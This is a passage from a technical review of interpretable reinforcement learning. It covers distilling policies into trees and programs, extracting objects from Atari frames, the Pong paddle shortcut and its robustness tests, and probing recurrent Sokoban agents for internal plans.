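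The results in Karel, a grid world for a simple robot, are more relevant to observation spaces. Programs in Karel use a few handcrafted tests such as "front is clear", whereas the networks in earlier comparisons could receive the whole grid. A network that received the whole grid scored a perfect 1.00 on two small-grid tasks but 0.00 on the same tasks in a 100 × 100 grid. A network that received sparse observations like the program's, plus its own previous action, scored 1.00 on four of the five tasks at both sizes. This network also had a simpler architecture, so the inputs may not account for the whole improvement. Still, some of the advantage credited to readable programs probably came from the programs' observations.

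### Measuring interpretability without readers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared about 40,000 distilled policies on 16 tasks. The policies were decision trees, trees with slanted splits, weighted sums and small neural networks. Asking people to judge so many policies would be impractical, so the study used two substitutes for simulatability. The time a policy takes to choose an action stands for the work a person would do to calculate it, and the policy's size in bytes stands for the work of reading the whole policy.

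To make these measurements comparable, Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, with every calculation written out in sequence. For example, a weighted sum for Mountain Car becomes three lines of arithmetic, one per action, followed by comparisons to find the largest result. Without unfolding, policies of the same type received almost the same interpretability score even when their sizes were very different.

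The two measures, speed and size, sometimes rank policies differently. Trees were faster than neural networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A tree gave the best compromise between score and interpretability in Pong, and a small neural network did in LunarLander.

Some relatively interpretable policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers in its object-centric form, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. A policy solved a task if it reached a threshold score, which for Pong was 14 points out of a possible 21. The researchers also lowered some thresholds they considered too strict, especially for simulated robots. No policy reached the threshold of 2,000 in Seaquest, which has 180 input numbers.

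Kohler and colleagues attribute the Seaquest failure to its many dimensions, but the game also has 18 actions, compared with Pong's six, and they limited their trees to 128 nodes. Only about 400 of their 40,000 policies were for Atari games, so the search there was also much less thorough. INTERPRETER's results suggest that a large number of inputs doesn't always prevent success. Removing inputs that never change cut Seaquest from 172 features to 54, and INTERPRETER's programs at least came close to their teacher's score. If the teacher plays badly, though, that is easier than reaching a fixed threshold.

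To find out which tasks allow interpretable policies, the 2025 study trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the two interpretability measures, decision time and policy size, from attributes of each task. The number of state dimensions accounted for 80.9 percent of the total importance when predicting decision time, followed by the length of the expert's episodes at 11.4 percent. When predicting policy size, the number of state dimensions accounted for only 35.5 percent, while three reward attributes (the expert's score, the threshold, and the gap between them) together accounted for 48.4 percent.

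The result for decision time follows partly from how it is measured, because a weighted sum of 180 inputs takes more multiplications than one of 20. The study also used only 16 tasks, and the three with the most dimensions were all Atari games, so the random forest can't separate the effect of dimension from the effects of other features those games share.

The analysis does not measure the effect of names. Every task had named variables or object coordinates, and neither measure would change meaningfully if the names were removed. If someone renamed "ball height" to "F7" in the Pong program, it would run just as fast and be slightly smaller, so it would score as equally or more interpretable.

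### Dimension, naming or difficulty?

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports scores for tasks with few inputs. Ringer and Tokic distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, or endpoints, then pruned the trees. The table shows scores before pruning.

| Task | Input numbers | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | −101 | −102 |
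| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

HalfCheetah has fewer inputs than Pong, and all of them have physical meanings, yet Ringer and Tokic's tree lost 44 percent of the network's score. They suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. The robot has six motors, and a tree with 1,024 leaves and a fixed output at each can produce at most 1,024 combinations of motor settings. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and lost only 4 percent, but its teacher scored just 4,189. A tree that loses little of its teacher's score may therefore still score lower than one that loses nearly half, if its teacher was much weaker. Ringer and Tokic's tree would easily pass the 2025 study's threshold of 3,000.

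Even among simulated robots, more inputs do not always make a tree harder to find. INTERPRETER matched its teachers on HalfCheetah, with 17 inputs, and Swimmer, with eight, but failed on Walker2d, with 17, and Hopper, with 11. Hopper has fewer inputs than HalfCheetah but has to balance on one leg, which suggests that the difficulty of the control task matters. The disagreement over HalfCheetah shows that results also depend on the distillation method.

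Pruning can show that a tree was larger than its task required. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, Ringer and Tokic reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average score fell only from 236.5 to 206.4. They caution that leaf count may be a poor measure of interpretability, because a larger tree with clear attributes can be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

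I think named variables are necessary for a readable tree but far from sufficient. Names determine whether a person can understand an individual split, as *ReShap*'s unnamed features show. Readability also depends on how many splits a good policy needs, which varies with the difficulty of the task, the number of inputs and how well the variables suit the decision.

There is little evidence about human readers. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies, and they rated INTERPRETER's program the most interpretable. One of the other policies was a set of long polynomials over named ball and paddle positions, so the participants were not comparing named inputs with unnamed ones. They did not have to predict what any policy would do, and the instructions told them they need not read the policies carefully. None of these studies gave people the same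 policy with and without its variable names.

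## What is lost when those variables must be extracted from pixels?

VIPER's Pong tree and INTERPRETER's programs received object positions that other software had computed. An agent given only pixels must find the objects itself, and it can miss them, misplace them or confuse one with another. Most measurements of what is lost come from Atari games, where researchers can compare the agent's estimates with the true positions.

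### Getting objects out of a frame

Much of this research takes its object positions from a software package that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced in *OCAtari* (2023). OCAtari lists each object's category, position, size and colour, and can find objects in two ways. The vision method looks for known colours in known places. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the score have the same colour, so the code tells them apart by where each can appear. The memory method decodes the console's 128 bytes, which Kundu's networks received raw. To learn what each byte meant, the researchers had people and programs play while the vision method tracked the objects. They then correlated each object's properties with each byte, and changed bytes to see what moved on the screen.

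Both methods contain a lot of knowledge about each game. People decided that an object is a small thing the player can interact with, so the maze in Ms. Pac-Man counts as background and does not appear in the list. The memory method can supply more than the screen shows, because it keeps track of objects that blink or pass behind others. These inputs give an agent an advantage over a pixel agent, and this advantage has nothing to do with readability.

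In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Atari Domain through a Surrogate Model*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) used sprites, the small fixed pictures that represent a game's objects, to convert frames into symbolic descriptions. They then trained an interpretable surrogate to copy a deep agent's actions from those descriptions. The deep agent still received pixels, so, as with VIPER, a close match between their actions would not show that the agent computes the symbols internally.

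Unsupervised object discovery needs less knowledge of the game. SPACE, a widely used method, trains a network without labeled objects to redraw each frame from separate descriptions of the objects and the background. It struggles with Atari, where an object may be only a few pixels wide. Delfosse and colleagues compared detectors by F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. Across seven games, SPACE averaged 31.5 out of 100 (and only 10.7 in Pong), a later method called SPOC averaged 77.3, and OCAtari's memory method averaged 93.9. The memory method was scored against OCAtari's own vision method, so its figure partly measures agreement between two pieces of handcrafted code.

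A third approach uses pretrained vision models. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called INSIGHT. The researchers recorded about 10,000 frames per game, used one pretrained vision model to outline the objects and another to track them between frames, and trained a small, fast network to predict the resulting coordinates. This method needs no colour rules or memory maps, but people still have to specify which coordinate belongs to which object before anyone can read the policy.

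### From objects to relations to actions

The most developed design for readable Atari agents is SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It splits the policy into three stages:

frames → objects → relations → action

An extractor produces the list of objects. Fixed functions compute relations from it, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER distils the network into a decision tree. In one Skiing state, for example, the tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance between the player and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

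By design, the tree receives information about the screen only through the object list, so in the earlier notation *z* is the only route from the image to the action. A successful SCoBot therefore shows that a good agent can be built with this structure. It doesn't show whether an ordinary network trained on images has the same structure.

The tree depends more on the relations than the network does. When the researchers removed them and left only object properties, the network's score fell noticeably in one game out of nine, Seaquest, while the tree's fell in six. A network can compute the difference between two positions itself, but a tree needs it as an input, as INTERPRETER's results also suggested.

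After 20 million frames of training, SCoBots scored about as well as pixel agents or better. With no human selecting their relations, they averaged 17.2 in Pong against 16.4 for pixel agents, 97.1 in Boxing against 90.3, and 2,777 in Kangaroo against 790. The pixel agents were a fairly weak baseline, though. On an older version of the games that never repeats an action at random, the same pixel method scored 13,297 in Kangaroo. The researchers did not run SCoBots on that version.

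All these SCoBots received their objects from OCAtari. To imitate a worse extractor, the researchers dropped 5 percent of detections and added random noise with a standard deviation of three pixels to the positions. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But the researchers tested the networks before VIPER turned them into trees, and the simulated errors were independent of one another. A real detector may miss the same small object for many frames in a row, which an agent can't correct by averaging.

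### Scores with learned objects

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced OCAtari's objects with learned ones. They used SPACE with extra training to find moving objects and to describe the same object similarly in consecutive frames. Another program grouped these descriptions into object types, and a simple tracker matched objects across frames to give their speeds. The last stage extracted if-then rules from the trained network instead of a tree.

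The system is only partly "unsupervised". OCAtari supplied the number and names of the object types in each game. The researchers also specified the region of the screen where moving objects can appear and how many of each type to expect. The relations came from SCoBots, either as a full list or as a list pruned to the relations people had judged relevant.

The table shows scores for two-layer networks and the rules derived from them. Pong uses the pruned list and Boxing uses the full list, the set-ups where rules over learned objects did best. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

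| Objects | What chooses the action | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OCAtari | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Learned | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| From OCAtari | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None (pixels) | Network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, replacing OCAtari's objects with learned ones lowered the network's score by 2.2 points. Turning the network into rules lowered the score more, by 4.0 points, even with OCAtari's objects. In Boxing, turning the network into rules barely lowered the score with OCAtari's objects, but learned objects lowered the network's score by 28 points. Both changes together lowered the score by 41.2 points, well over the sum of the separate drops, so faulty perception seems to hurt rules more than networks.

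The score of 14.4 shows that rules over relations extracted from images can play Pong well, but the result is fragile. Grandien and colleagues trained each agent only once. With a network of one hidden layer instead of two, switching to learned objects lowered the Pong score from 14.6 to −1.0, even though the pruned list stayed the same.

Errors can enter at every stage before the action. In Pong, the detector often missed the ball. In Skiing, the classifier labelled many trees as the player, and the system identified only about four in five objects correctly. Skiing never reached the action stage because its rewards arrive so late that agents need other help to learn it. The software assigns zero to any relation involving an object it has not found, so when it loses the ball in Pong, the vertical distance from paddle to ball becomes zero, as if the two were level.

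The detection scores did not predict how much each game would lose. Boxing had the best F-score of the three games, yet it lost far more than Pong. The tracker, which the detection test left out, may be the reason. It can fail badly when objects overlap for several frames, as two boxers at close range may do. The study did not test this explanation.

The final rules were also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there were too many, that the conditions were long, and that several rules with different actions could apply to the same state.

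INSIGHT lost much less. Its policy is a set of short equations over object coordinates, and its extractor continues to train on rewards while the policy learns. Luo and colleagues compared it with two networks. One has the same encoder architecture but is not trained on object labels. The other is trained to find objects as INSIGHT is, but chooses actions from the predicted coordinates alone.

| Game | INSIGHT's equations | Network without object training | Network on coordinates |
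|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 |

In six games, the network on coordinates did worse than the network without object training, but INSIGHT's equations, which also use only coordinates, did not. The difference comes from training, where the equations imitate a separate network that explores the game using the encoder's full internal representation. Coordinates therefore seem to be enough to express a good policy in these games, even though it is hard to discover one from coordinates alone.

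Letting rewards adjust the extractor also made a large difference. When Luo and colleagues froze the extractor before policy learning, scores fell in all five games in their main comparison. An earlier system, DiffSES, searched for symbolic policies that used objects extracted by a frozen SPACE model. It scored 20.2 in Pong, close to INSIGHT, but only 792 in Space Invaders.

INSIGHT can score well even when its coordinates are inaccurate. With the screen's width and height each set to 1, the average error for objects that the policy uses was 0.013 in Pong but 0.148 in Freeway, or about 12 pixels on an 84-pixel screen. The policy still scored 32.7 in Freeway, above the human reference score of 29.6. So an equation can work well even when a variable named after a car's position holds an inaccurate value, and a reader who takes the name literally will misunderstand what the policy responds to.

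### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down and scores a point when the other misses the ball. Delfosse and colleagues followed the decisions of a SCoBots tree and found that it chose its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6 percent. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

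To test this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it in play. This would hardly affect a person who watches the ball, but both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps of the pixel agents had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing sensibly. Such a map can show that the opponent's paddle is important, but not that the agent uses it to locate the ball.

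Once the researchers had identified the problem, they fixed it easily by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents. These agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. In another version, the researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and those agents did not depend on the opponent either.

Named variables helped people find the shortcut but did not stop agents from learning it. INTERPRETER's program also contained it, and one of INSIGHT's policies apparently did too. In one example, that policy's action was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball.

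### What happens when the game changes

The Pong result led to a broader test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). The test used HackAtari, which alters Atari games by overwriting the console's memory as they run. Some alterations change only colours, while others change how the game behaves, usually to make it easier. In "lazy enemy" Pong, for instance, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer reveals where the ball is going.

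The researchers trained agents on the original games and tested them on the altered ones without further training. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, from 30 episodes across three seeds. They measured the change as

change = [(new score − random score) − (old score − random score)] / |old score − random score|

where each random score comes from the same version of the game as the score beside it. The standard pixel agent, trained with an algorithm called PPO, fell from 18 to −15 in lazy-enemy Pong. If random play scores about −21 in both versions, the change is (6 − 39)/39, a loss of about 85 percent.

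IMPALA, a pixel agent with a different training method and a larger network, depended less on the shortcut and fell only from 9 to 6. More than 120 people played 15 of the games and one variation of each. Their average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, so most of the variations were not harder in themselves.

Blüml and colleagues compared PPO agents that received pixels, masks or symbolic object lists on the same 15 variations. Colour changes had little effect on the symbolic agents. SCoBots held up best, losing less than 30 percent in nine games. But most gameplay changes still caused large losses for all object-based agents. The comparison was not quite even, because the pixel agents trained for 200 million frames and the mask agents for only 40 million.

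*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, using 40 million frames for every type of input. Its method, OCCAM, keeps the input as an image but removes everything except the objects. "Object masks" preserve the objects' appearance, "binary masks" replace each object with a white box, and "planes" use a separate image for each type of object. The table lists scores before and after a change to the game.

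| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Symbolic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours | 93 → 9 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 91 → 92 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | 17 → −7 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −19 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 22 | 31 → 0 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 7,888 → 8,104 | 7,948 → 2,909 | 7,958 → 2,703 | 7,990 → 2,883 | 3,285 → 3,111 |

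The object inputs helped greatly in recoloured Boxing, partly because of how the researchers obtained them. OCAtari's memory method gets positions without using colours, and a binary mask contains no colours. A learned extractor might well fail to recognise a boxer in an unfamiliar colour, which would give the policy bad positions. None of these studies tested a learned extractor on the altered games.

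In Pong, the symbolic list did worst. It gives the opponent's height as a separate number, which makes the shortcut very easy to learn. Every kind of mask did better, although they all still showed the opponent. Blüml and colleagues conclude from the OCCAM results that an agent can avoid the shortcut without full symbols. They suggest that a network designed for images favours things that are close together, and the ball, unlike the opponent, touches the agent's paddle. But the pixel agent had the same kind of network, so this preference can't be the whole explanation.

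Masks reduced this shortcut but left the policy network as opaque as before. A person can inspect a SCoBots tree for relations between paddles, but not this network. If every Pong agent had used masks, the shortcut might have been a smaller problem, but researchers might also have been less likely to notice it.

The Riverraid result shows that people can leave out an important variable and be unable to tell from the agents' original scores. The masks removed the river because it did not count as an object. Agents still scored about 8,000 in the original game, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. When the researchers straightened the river, these agents lost almost two thirds of their score, while the pixel agent, which could see the banks, lost nothing.

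A symbolic list can also reduce performance even when its positions are correct. In Breakout, agents given the list scored 33, compared with 148 for agents given pixels and 259 for agents given binary masks. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the loss of spatial information, but their symbolic agents also used a different kind of network and received two frames instead of four.

### Can an unexplained extractor be part of an explanation?

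A learned extractor is a neural network that nobody has explained. If an opaque network locates the ball, a decision tree that moves the paddle because "the ball is above the paddle" explains only the last part of the decision. This objection barely applies to OCAtari, whose extraction rules people can read, but it does apply to SPACE and INSIGHT.

The usual reply is that people can test the extractor without understanding how it works internally, because they can compare its outputs with the true positions. Grandien and colleagues discovered in this way that their system mistook trees for skiers. An end-to-end pixel agent has no such intermediate output to check. If it plays badly, its score doesn't show whether it failed to see the skier or chose the wrong direction.

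This is a good reply, but it depends on having true positions to compare with. Atari researchers get them from OCAtari, so even evaluating a learned extractor relies on handcrafted knowledge. For a robot with a camera, someone would have to label images or add other sensors. The test also covers only the situations in the test set. Grandien and colleagues collected their frames from random play, which may never reach some of the states that a skilled agent does.

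High average accuracy is not enough either, as Boxing showed. Only errors that change an action matter, and these may be rare. An evaluation of an extractor could weight each error by how much reward the agent loses because of it, much as VIPER weights its training examples.

In INSIGHT, rewards also change the extractor during policy learning. Luo and colleagues found that this usually made coordinates more accurate for the objects the policy used, but slightly less accurate overall in Enduro, Space Invaders and Freeway. An accuracy test done before policy learning would therefore be out of date. Rewards could also push a coordinate away from an object's true position in ways that happen to help the policy, so that a variable labeled as a position also encodes other information.

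Researchers could test how the extractor's errors affect a trained policy by keeping the policy fixed and replacing the extracted positions with true ones, one object at a time. If the score rises, the errors were lowering it. If the score falls, the policy had come to rely on the errors, and its equations do not mean quite what their variable names suggest.

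## Does the evidence of planning in Sokoban agents depend on a simplified board?

Atari researchers needed named inputs because they wanted policies that people could read. Researchers who study the puzzle game Sokoban instead started from an ordinary neural network and found a plan inside it, in the form of activations that predict where it will push each box many moves later. The network's input contains only the current positions of the walls, boxes, targets and player, so a simplified board can't supply the plan directly, whereas CartPole's four numbers include the pole's angle. The simplified board could still have made the plan easier to find, or given it a tidier form than it would have in an agent that sees pictures.

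### The game and the network

A Sokoban player moves around a walled board and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The standard research levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board. The outer squares are always wall, which leaves an 8 × 8 area for play.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that the later studies analyzed. An LSTM is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid, and the network updates each position from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere. The DRC's grid has 32 channels, meaning 32 numbers at each position. DRC(3,3) stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack for three passes,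 or "ticks", before each move.

The DRC is "model-free", which means it has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that it plans anyway. DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of unseen levels after a billion training steps. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 percent on levels with seven. Trained DRC networks also solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave them extra time by forcing them to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. This behaviour is what we would expect from a planner, but it doesn't show what the network computes while it waits.

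### Three inputs for the same game

Three later papers studied the internals of DRC networks, and none used the original input. They are *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The last studied the network trained for the 2024 paper.

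| Study | Input | Numbers in total | One square of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues, 2019 | 80 × 80 × 3 image | 19,200 | An 8 × 8 colour sprite (192 numbers) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 10 × 10 × 3 image | 300 | One coloured pixel (3 numbers) |
| Bush and colleagues, 2025 | 8 × 8 × 7 array | 448 | A one-hot code (7 numbers) |

The 10 × 10 image is a symbolic observation, though it looks like a pixel one, because each kind of square is encoded as its own colour. The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues captions this input as symbolic. Bush and colleagues' board is smaller because they left out the border of walls.

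Replacing sprites with codes also saves the agent less visual work than it would in Atari. Each square shows one of only seven things, such as a wall, a box, or a box on a target, and sprites never overlap or stop halfway between squares. A program could identify any square by comparing its 192 pixel values with seven stored pictures, which is easier than finding Pong's flickering ball.

### Reading the plan one square at a time

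Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan as labels on individual squares. One label gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the other gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. Because the labels depend on the agent's later moves, the researchers had to let it finish each level before they could label the earlier positions.

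They then trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. A "1 × 1" probe received only the 32 numbers at the grid position matching the square. It had 160 parameters, too few to compute a plan itself. A "3 × 3" probe also received the neighbouring positions. For comparison, they trained probes of both sizes on the raw board. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the network's second layer. Each is an average of the scores that Bush and colleagues list for the five answers.

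| What the probe receives | Box direction, 1 × 1 | Box direction, 3 × 3 | Agent direction, 1 × 1 | Agent direction, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's activations | 93 | 95 | 86 | 89 |
| Raw board | 25 | 52 | 23 | 46 |

The raw-board scores are the most direct evidence that the result did not come from the handcrafted input. The code for one square shows only whether a box is there now, which tells a linear probe little about where the box will go. With the network's 32 numbers for the same square, a probe can usually predict this. Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the raw-board scores but hardly changes the scores from the network's numbers, so the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square's own position.

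Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions for the next ten steps. Probes given a layer's entire grid predicted these actions only slightly better than probes given the raw board, so the network seems to store a map of routes instead.

Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same thing in 2024 using the colour-coded board. They trained and tested their probes on the hardest standard levels, giving them 192 numbers per square, taken from all three layers. The F1 score was 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

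In both studies the stored plan improved while the agent waited. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to reach the same rate when it was 14 squares long. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles, so most of them seem to give the agent more time to plan.

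### Changing the plan

To check that the network uses the plan, both groups also altered it. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. It normally takes the short one. A trained probe has a set of weights for each answer, and the researchers added these weights to the activations at chosen positions:

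new activations = old activations + probe weights for the desired answer

They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those for random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's path | Agent's path, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
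|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between vectors. Some of the 56.2 percent success rate in layer 1 may therefore come from disturbing the network in any way. This doesn't explain the results in layer 3, where random vectors almost never redirected a box.

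Taufeeque and colleagues used a harder test. They intervened at ordinary moments in difficult levels, where most alternative moves are bad ones. Their method makes the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α:

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) × max(0, α − *p*·*h*)

Here *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the probe's weights for the desired direction. If the output *p*·*h* is 4 and α is 30, the formula adds just enough of *p* to *h* to raise the output to 30. If the output is already above 30, the formula adds nothing.

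Changing the box direction in this way redirected the push in 49.3 percent of cases. The change often had no effect when it would have sent a box somewhere useless, such as against a wall that the box could never leave. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. By this "best-case" measure, the success rate was 82.5 percent. Changing the agent's direction worked much less often, with a rate of 7.1 percent on average and 20.7 percent in the best case.

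These figures look much worse than the 90 to 99 percent that Bush and colleagues report for agent paths, but the experiments differ too much to attribute the gap to the input format. Bush and colleagues offered two workable paths and kept the change in place along a whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, so the rest of the stored plan contradicted the change. They also included moments when the agent was pushing a box, during which the network seems to follow its box plan.

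### From probes to weights

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that they could do without probes. They inspected all 96 channels across the three layers. In many, a high value at a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction. If a box must go down two squares and then right two squares, the "down" channels are active at the first two squares of its route and the "right" channels at the next two. Long-term channels hold moves for later. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one of these channels holds the second push until the first has happened.

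The researchers called 59 of the channels "path channels" because they hold routes for boxes, the agent or both. Another 16 hold the next action or the positions of objects. The remaining 21 have no label because the researchers could not work out what they do.

To test this division, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 percent. These results show that the path channels hold most of the information the network carries from step to step. The other 37 may still be important, because erasing a channel's stored values has little effect if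 the network can recompute them at every step.

The network builds routes using weights that the paper calls plan extension kernels, which connect a path channel to itself at the next tick, shifted by one square. If "right" is active at a square, these kernels activate "right" at the next square along. Some extend routes forwards from boxes, and others extend them backwards from targets. Weaker kernels connect different directions, such as down and right, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along a route until it fades and another can take over. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route is left.

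The researchers checked parts of this account by altering the network. In one level, they forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through it. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes stayed active together. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 helped the network hold longer routes, and it solved a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

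The explanation is still partial, because more than a fifth of the channels have no label and some labels fit loosely. When the researchers predicted each channel's activity from the current board and future moves, the average correlation was 66.4 percent for box channels but only 48.0 percent for channels that combine several directions, not far above the 40.2 percent for channels with no label. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since a linear prediction doesn't capture rejected routes or gradual changes.

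Most of the analysis concerns a single trained network, but the paper reports that the main results, including the extension kernels and the competition between routes, also hold in four more networks trained from different random starting points. This makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run, but it doesn't test whether the mechanism depends on the input format.

Bush and colleagues compare the network's planning to a search that works forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reserved the word "search" for generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value, and they thought, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. However, their 2025 paper describes competing routes and a form of backtracking, and likens path activations to estimates of value. The two groups disagree about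 how to define search, and changing the input would not resolve that.

### Where spatial alignment comes in

Bush and colleagues assumed from the start that the network's grid would match the squares of the board, and most of the later evidence relies on that match.

| Evidence | Role of spatial alignment |
|---|---|
| Extra waiting time helps | None |
| Probes on single squares | Each probe receives the grid position that matches its square |
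| Redirecting a route | Researchers change the positions that match squares on the route |
| Erasing path channels | Needed to label the channels, but not to erase them |
| Extension kernels | A shift of one grid position means a move of one square |
| Running the network on larger boards | The same weights apply to more positions, one per extra square |

The match does not have to be exact. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, many channels are offset by one or two squares. The researchers corrected each channel separately by trying every shift of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the one that fitted best.

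If the network's activations were not aligned with the squares of the board, the plan would be harder to find even if it were there. Bush and colleagues note that one would then have to probe all of a layer's activations. Their network has 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 of these per layer, so a probe with five possible outputs would need 10,240 parameters instead of 160. A separate probe would also have to be trained for each square, because a probe trained on one square would not work on another. The explanation of the extension kernels would be affected more, because it depends on a weight moving a route one square in a particular direction, such as right, and weights have no direction in a network without a grid.

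### Sprites fit the grid too

It would be natural to credit this alignment to the symbolic board, but the original sprite images offered it as well. The encoder that Guez and colleagues used has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The distance a filter moves at each step is its stride. The first layer has a stride of 4, which turns 80 pixels into 20 positions. The second has a stride of 2, which turns those 20 positions into 10. One step across the final grid therefore covers

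4 × 2 = 8 pixels

which is the width of one sprite. The encoder's output is a 10 × 10 × 32 grid, with one position for every square.

Each position in the sprite agent's encoder draws on more than its own square. The filters are 8 and 4 pixels wide, so a position draws on 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels across, or two and a half squares. The encoder for the colour-coded board has two layers of 4 × 4 filters with no striding, so each position draws on 7 × 7 squares. In this respect, the sprite agent's encoder keeps squares more separate than the encoder of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues explained.

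The encoder's strides may match the sprite width partly by luck, since the encoder that Guez and colleagues built for Atari begins with the same two strides. The match would disappear if the sprites were 10 pixels wide. The image would be 100 pixels wide, and the same encoder would produce about 13 positions for 10 squares, so a position might fall in the middle of one square or across the border between two.

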